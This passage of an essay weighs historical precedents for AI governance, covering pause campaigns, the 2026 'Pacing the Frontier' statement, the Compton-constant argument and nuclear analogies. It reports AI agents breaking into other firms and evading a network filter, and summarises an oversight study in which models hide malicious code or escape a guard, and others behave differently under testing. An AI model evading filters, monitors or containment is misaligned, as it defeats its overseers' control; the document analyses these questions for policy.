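Campaigners have used these precedents. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter said that society had paused other dangerous technologies, including human cloning and the editing of inheritable human genes. Over 30,000 people signed, including Musk. No major laboratory stopped, and Musk started his own AI company that year. Vermeer writes that the proposal was "promptly ignored", even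 by many of its authors and signatories. He thinks a moratorium is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, though a shocking incident might change that.

The Institute tried again in 2025 with a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures. This proposal is closer to Asilomar than the first one was, because it ties the end of the pause to conditions instead of a date. But its conditions are much harder to meet than Asilomar's, and the prohibition could last indefinitely if scientists don't reach a broad consensus.

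In June 2026 AI companies began to ask for the means to slow down. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a global slowdown would probably be good and that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. The headline is stronger than those words. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that, days later, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could make coordinated action possible, including a slowdown when needed.

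On 28 July, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who included Amodei, asked the American government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do the research for the next AI systems. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all working at companies that build frontier models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day.

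The statement asks for less than the 2023 letter did. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stresses that the statement calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and reports its argument that no single company or country can slow things down alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, thinks the signatures matter more than the wording because they show how many insiders expect automated research to speed up soon and are frightened of it. Like the biologists of 1974, the signatories are warning about their own work, but Berg's group stopped the experiments before asking for advice.

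Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In the textbook version, two rivals would both prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, but each does even better by racing while the other slows. Each therefore races, whatever it expects the other to do. They can avoid this outcome if each can check what the other is doing and resume racing as soon as the other cheats. The tools requested in July would allow this kind of checking, which is where biological weapons control failed.

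The summer's events don't entirely fit this description, since OpenAI did stop some work on its own. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced it to pause training. He also told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself. In August the company announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and it held back its largest planned run until the end of the month. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around a network filter, OpenAI announced another pause, and Reuters relayed a report that it had shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

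These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks without collapsing, which many people had doubted. They would hardly count as resisted temptations under AI Impacts' definition, because a company whose agents break into other firms faces lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, and so has its own reasons to stop until it can control the agents. A pause to protect the public from a model that works as intended would be a harder test, and no company has yet announced one that lasted.

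Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed three steps to go beyond voluntary pauses. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would then cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would too. A company can take that step without falling far behind its competitors. Coordination is harder, partly because an agreement between competitors to delay their products may break antitrust law unless the government approves it.

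The Trump administration has refused to slow AI development. Late in September the president said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and vowed never to stifle AI. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord cannot be enforced in court. Nixon could give up biological weapons because his advisers saw little use for them, but Trump regards AI as a source of American power. Campaigners who want him to follow Nixon's example would have to persuade him that an uncontrolled model endangers the country that builds it.

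## How to test a historical comparison, and what comparisons do to opinion

Nixon's decision on biological weapons is one of many precedents in the debate about AI, and supporters of almost any policy can find one that supports their position. Historians and political scientists have studied how governments choose precedents, largely because officials have often chosen badly. Two of their books provide a short test for any comparison.

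### Four steps for checking a comparison

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught American officials how to use history and published their methods in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which includes the swine flu scare of 1976 as a case. A soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a virus that officials linked to the 1918 pandemic, which had killed over half a million Americans. President Ford then announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health who advised the government, asked what new evidence would persuade his colleagues to store the vaccine instead of injecting it, and nobody gave him a proper answer. The pandemic never came, but more than 40 million people were vaccinated, and a few of them developed a rare paralysis.

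Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines why the United States sent ground troops to Vietnam in 1965. President Johnson's advisers were thinking of Korea, where American troops had saved the South from a Northern invasion. George Ball, the under secretary of state, objected that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion. He thought Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces had defeated the French in 1954, was a better comparison, but he did not persuade his colleagues. Khong concluded that policymakers tend to pick a case for its surface similarities and keep it even when the evidence goes against it.

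Together the books suggest four steps.

1. Name the inference. Say what should be true of AI if the earlier case is a good guide.
2. List the likenesses and differences that bear on that inference, and ignore the others.
3. Look for a rival case that points somewhere else, as Ball did.
4. Ask, as Alexander did, what evidence would make the comparison fail.

People most often skip the first step, which is to turn the comparison into a specific claim. "AI is like the bomb" is too vague to test, but someone can check the claim that inspectors could verify an AI treaty because they verify the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

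### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

A 2025 proposal is good practice for testing a comparison because it rests on a single, well-documented episode. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that the race to AGI ends with humanity losing control of the Earth. The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist who directed much of the early work on the atomic bomb. Max Tegmark, a co-author, told *The Guardian* that companies building superintelligence should calculate this number before they go ahead, as Compton's physicists had done before the Trinity test.

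Tegmark's argument contains two inferences. The first, about duty, is that people who might destroy the world should first work out how likely that is. The second, about method, is that AI developers can work it out because the physicists could.

Edward Teller raised the danger that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere in the summer of 1942, when Oppenheimer had gathered a few theorists at Berkeley. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until it fused too. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report in 1946.

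They compared the rate at which heated air gains energy from fusion with the rate at which it loses energy as its electrons radiate light. The burning can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Both rates rise with the square of the air's density, so which is larger depends only on temperature. They had no good measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed a reactivity that they called rather extravagant. In the report's abstract, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes, they conclude that losses to radiation "always overcompensate the gains", whatever the temperature.

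The ratio of energy losses to gains, which the report calls the safety factor, fell to only about 1.6 at a temperature above 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than a fission bomb. Reaching that temperature would require a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. Even then, the electrons would lose further energy in collisions with light, a process called Compton scattering. The report still recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and experiments were lacking.

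### Three in a million

None of this produces a probability. The famous figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations came out slightly lower. In his own memoir, published three years earlier, Compton gave no figure and wrote only that the physicists needed a firm conclusion that their bombs could not explode the air or the sea. In 1976 Bethe rejected the number, arguing that ignition had never been a matter of probability because it was impossible.

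The figure has also changed in retelling. *The Guardian* gave it as one in three million. Engels and colleagues call the story apocryphal and give the figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million. The largest version is 90 times the smallest, but the difference doesn't seem to have affected anyone's argument. This suggests that people cite the number mainly to show that someone did a calculation.

A probability could still make sense as the chance that the physicists had made a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that for very small risks this chance can matter more than the result of the calculation. The total risk is

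P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose, for illustration, that the argument gives a risk of zero, that it has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that ignition would have a 1% chance if it were. The total risk is then ten in a million, over three times Compton's supposed limit. American weapons scientists later made a mistake of this sort. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had treated as inert took part in the reaction.

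### Why nobody can yet calculate a Compton constant

The similarities support Tegmark's conclusion about duty. In both cases a small group takes a risk on behalf of everyone else, the damage could be permanent, and a rival gives the group a reason to hurry. If the physicists were right to stop and calculate the risk while they thought they were racing Hitler, lack of time is a weak excuse for AI companies not to do the same.

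The differences count against the inference about method.

| What made a bound possible | The atmosphere in 1945 | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One quantity that decides the outcome | Energy gained against energy lost | None that researchers agree on |
| A worst case for whatever is unknown | Nitrogen that reacts implausibly easily | No known ceiling on what a future model could do |
| Tests that stay valid | Nitrogen behaves the same in every experiment | A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is in a test |

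The paper makes one of the more serious attempts at measurement. It pits AI models against each other in four games. One model, called Houdini, tries to get away with something, such as hiding malicious code in a program or escaping from a fictional company, and another, called the Guard, tries to stop it. The paper scores the models with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, under which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. It then estimates how often people could control a system rated 400 points above the first overseer by using a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in a debating game, but only 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game.

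These results are discouraging, but they are averages over particular models and games, whereas the physicists had a limit that covered every temperature. Role-playing an escape is also very different from escaping, as the paper acknowledges. And there were far too few games to support a figure like Compton's three in a million. After *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Each pair of models played 50 escape games, so even a perfect record would have shown only that the Guard fails less than about 6% of the time. Reaching Compton's figure would take a million perfect games, all of them similar to a real escape attempt.

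Nuclear power is the obvious rival case, since a reactor, like an AI company, combines complicated machinery with fallible people. Engels and colleagues mention the American limit on accidents that damage a reactor's core, which is one per 10,000 reactor-years. Engineers estimate the risk from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. By the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, and five large ones had melted down (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, more than three times the American limit, although no American regulator would have licensed the Chernobyl design. Reactor engineers corrected their estimates after each accident, but the designers of a superintelligence that escaped human control might not get the chance. The rival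 case therefore strengthens the argument about duty, because regulators already require such estimates, but it also gives a reason to distrust the estimates themselves.

The inference about method would be much stronger if someone proved a limit that held for every model of a certain type, however it was trained. In 2023, Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed working towards this with mathematical proofs that an AI system meets a safety specification. Nobody has produced such a proof for a frontier model, and until somebody does, any Compton constant a company publishes will be an opinion. Tegmark's own estimate is over 90%, and many developers would put it far lower. No calculation can settle that disagreement at present, whereas anyone who doubted the physicists' answer could check the energy balance.

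### Hatz's defence of imperfect comparisons

A comparison that fails this test as a source of policy can still be useful. Hatz argues this against critics such as Klyman and Piliero, who think AI and nuclear technology are too different for the comparison to guide policy. She finds that researchers use the nuclear record as a source of concepts and warnings, and to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. None of these uses depends on the two technologies being closely similar.

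Concepts from a historical case can sharpen an argument about AI even when the cases differ. A 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues combines the logic of nuclear arms races with that of patent races, but its results do not depend on AI resembling a nuclear weapon. The researchers found that investing in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner, and that races between closely matched competitors are especially dangerous.

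Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, shows what can go wrong with borrowed concepts. He starts with Oppenheimer's image of the superpowers as two scorpions in a bottle, which strategists paired with the prisoner's dilemma. He suggests that the AI race is closer to Thomas Schelling's picture of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. That situation corresponds to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, the worst outcome is to hold back alone, so each side needs proof that the other is holding back too. In Chicken, the worst outcome is the crash, so a driver who expects the other to keep going should swerve. Which game fits depends on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing fear second place more than an AI catastrophe. The borrowed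 concepts help us see that question, but we can't answer it from nuclear history.

Gibbons finds a more practical use for one nuclear concept, the American president's power to order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, which members of Congress have introduced bills to limit. She thinks the comparison helps to the extent that it draws attention to a similar concentration of responsibility at AI companies, whose heads decide when to release a model that could do widespread harm. The likeness is partial because a company's board can in principle overrule its chief executive, though OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within five days.

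Hatz's claim that differences are "precisely what generate insight" is too strong for warnings. It is true when someone finds that a nuclear policy that worked would fail for AI, as critics of an IAEA for AI have done. But many of the warnings she lists depend on similarities. Ord's warning that rivals will quickly learn a leading project's ideas applies to AI only if AI companies leak roughly as Los Alamos did. The lesson of the Baruch Plan applies only if China sees American proposals roughly as Stalin did. Both warnings need the same checking as a proposal to copy the IAEA.

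The third use requires the least similarity between the two cases. Someone who proposes drastic international control over AI chips can point to the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme as evidence that serious people once considered similar measures. This gets the proposal a hearing, but it isn't evidence that the proposal would work. The same tactic also helps advocates of policies that Hatz et al. would dislike, since the Manhattan Project is a precedent for spending on a scale that would otherwise sound absurd. AI Frontiers adds that the nuclear comparison may raise false hopes about how well governments can stop models from spreading.

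### Luck and the nuclear record

Most people who propose copying nuclear institutions assume that they worked. According to Minval Politika, the September 2026 critique in *Foreign Affairs* argues that this assumption gives the institutions too much credit. Digi24 headlined its account with the warning that luck can run out.

The critique begins with the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan and South Korea gave up early programmes under heavy American pressure, including a threat to withdraw military support. Sweden and Switzerland stopped largely because of the cost, and Argentina and Brazil stopped after they became democracies. Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes. Governments that were determined enough and could withstand pressure, as in India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, got the bomb. Even China and France joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992.

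The list oversimplifies the case of Iraq, whose secret weapons programme grew after Israel's raid. It also separates pressure from institutions too sharply. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 under that same American pressure, and the treaty gave Washington a commitment to hold South Korea to and inspectors to check compliance. But the critique is right that the IAEA had powerful governments behind it. An AI agency that copied its rules without such backing would be much weaker.

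The second part of the critique is that the absence of nuclear war owed much to luck. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing the full extent of the Soviet nuclear weapons there. A Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. An American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons. Some people who favour the comparison accept this point. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI calls the first years of the Cold War perhaps the closest historical parallel to AI, but adds that there were "harrowing close calls and a great degree of luck".

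The 81 years without nuclear war are weak evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding it for all 81 years would have been 92%. At 1% a year it would still have been 44%, and at 2% it would have been 19%. Only an annual risk above about 3.6% would have brought it below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The record is therefore consistent with both a very safe system and one that was more likely than not to fail within a lifetime.

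Near misses provide more information, but people can read them differently. By one account, an officer named Vasily Arkhipov talked the submarine's captain out of firing. This might show that the world survived because one man kept calm, or that it helped to have a second senior officer on board whose agreement the captain needed. People who design controls for AI would draw different lessons from each reading.

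Hatz reports a related difficulty, raised by Ord, that we cannot directly observe what would have happened otherwise. Collections of successful restraint are biased because they leave out the failures, and finding more cases can reduce that bias, but there is no second Cold War to compare with the first. Analysts can partly address this by dividing the one history into smaller decisions, such as each country's choice about whether to build a bomb, and comparing those. This works fairly well for the spread of weapons, where dozens of governments made such choices, but helps much less with deterrence between superpowers.

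If luck played a large part in the nuclear case, someone could conclude that AI needs stricter control than nuclear weapons ever had, because the nuclear system was barely good enough and AI is harder to count and contain. The role of luck therefore doesn't by itself show that AI needs less control.

### Evidence on how comparisons affect people

A comparison may influence what people want governments to do, whether or not it is sound. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI. He groups them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (autocomplete, evolution), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what it is for (a weapon, the new electricity) or what it does to society (a pollutant, a threat to human survival). He lists nuclear weapons as an example of a strategic asset.

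He describes five stages at which such comparisons can affect policy.

- Invention: engineers and investors may have kept faith with electric cars in the early 2000s partly because people had begun to call them computers on wheels.
- Research: a comparison draws some disciplines to a subject and not others. Lawyers engaged more with software once they saw program code as similar to a legal text.
- The political agenda: campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines succeeded by describing the injuries. The same approach did less for the campaign against autonomous weapons.
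- Policymaking: early debates about nanotechnology borrowed from asbestos and genetically modified food. Officials who call AI a product tend to reach for product-safety law, which may miss dangers that arise during development.
- Courts: artists suing the makers of image generators called them collage tools, which would suggest copying. Their opponents preferred to compare the software to an inspector who measures every artwork, which would suggest fair use.

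Most of these are case histories, and in a case history it is very hard to separate a metaphor from the interests of the people who chose it. The artists called the software a collage tool because they wanted to win. Maas also writes that in some sense a metaphor can't be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. This is reasonable for an image, but when somebody uses the image to argue that a policy will work, the conclusion can be false.

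Experiments can isolate a metaphor's effect on opinion. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city. Everyone saw the same statistics, but some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting it. Over 70% of those who read about a beast proposed more police and tougher punishment, against about 55% of those who read about a virus. The virus group was more likely to suggest tackling causes such as poverty. The gap between the two groups was larger than the gap between Republicans and Democrats, yet hardly anyone named the metaphor when asked what had influenced them. Maas points out that most people in both groups still favoured law and order.

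Later studies of this effect have had mixed results. In 2014, Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment with several changes, including a version without a metaphor, and found no reliable effect across four studies. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinions about crime had shifted since their first study, so the original answer options no longer measured the same thing. They revised the options and reported the effect again. Together, the studies suggest that a single metaphor can change some people's opinions a little, under conditions that researchers don't fully understand.

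There is good evidence about which metaphors people use for AI. For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked a representative sample of Americans to give a metaphor for AI in their own words, and collected more than 12,000 responses over twelve months. The researchers sorted the metaphors into 20 main types and used language models to rate how human, warm and competent each metaphor made AI seem. Over the year, the ratings for human likeness rose by 34% and those for warmth by 41%. Together, the metaphors and ratings accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. But the study can't show whether the metaphors caused the trust, because people who already trust AI may choose friendlier metaphors.

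None of these studies tests the nuclear comparison. To do that, researchers would have to describe the same AI risk to three randomly chosen groups, one with the nuclear comparison, one with a different comparison and one with none, and then ask each group about specific policies. A reasonable guess is that the nuclear version would make people take the danger more seriously without helping them agree on a remedy, since politicians have used it to support both an inspectorate and a crash programme. The effect on officials may matter more. Khong's evidence from 1965 suggests they can be at least as attached to a comparison as the public, and CISAC warns that equating AI with nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the arms race's most dangerous moments.

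### Who gains from the comparison

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that talk of nuclear war diverts regulation from the harm AI is already doing. She has some knowledge of the nuclear side, because her earlier work included checking safety-critical software for nuclear power plants. A legislator who spends a year on superintelligence has less time for a faulty system that denies people benefits or misidentifies a suspect. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) similarly argues that researchers and policymakers dwell on the idea of AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. A study by King's College London had added to this fear by reporting that AI models chose to use nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises.

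The defenders' simplest reply is that people can worry about both. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, found support for this in three survey experiments in 2025 with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. This is strong evidence that such headlines don't distract the public from present harms. It is less relevant to Khlaaf's charge, which is about regulation, because legislators have limited time in a way that survey participants don't.

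The EU's AI Act shows that one law can address both the harms AI can do now, in areas such as hiring and policing, and the risks of the largest models. However, the Act drew on product-safety law, not nuclear precedents, so it does not show that legislators thinking mainly in nuclear terms would address both.

AI companies can also profit from the comparison. It makes their products sound powerful and can justify licences that established companies can afford and new ones can't. But they also have reasons to avoid it, because governments don't let private firms sell nuclear weapons. Companies that would lose from strict controls, such as Nvidia, reject the comparison. A speaker's interests are a good reason to check an argument carefully, but they don't show that it is wrong.

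Critics of AI's present harms have also used the nuclear comparison. In a 2019 essay, *Facial recognition is the plutonium of AI*, the media scholar Luke Stark argued that facial recognition is socially toxic whatever its makers intend. These systems reduce faces to numbers and sort people by them, and Stark thinks this encourages racial classification even when the software is accurate. Plutonium has a few legitimate uses under very tight control, and he wanted facial recognition limited in the same way and banned for nearly everything else.

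His comparison leads to a clearer conclusion than most, which is that governments should restrict the technology itself because better design or better motives won't remove the danger. The argument is serious when applied to police cameras that search a crowd, but weaker for a phone that checks whether its owner is holding it. The comparison is least helpful on enforcement. Governments could restrict plutonium because very few people ever had any, while hundreds of millions of people already use facial recognition. Asbestos may be a closer precedent, since builders had put it in homes and schools for decades before most governments acted, and owners are still paying to remove it.
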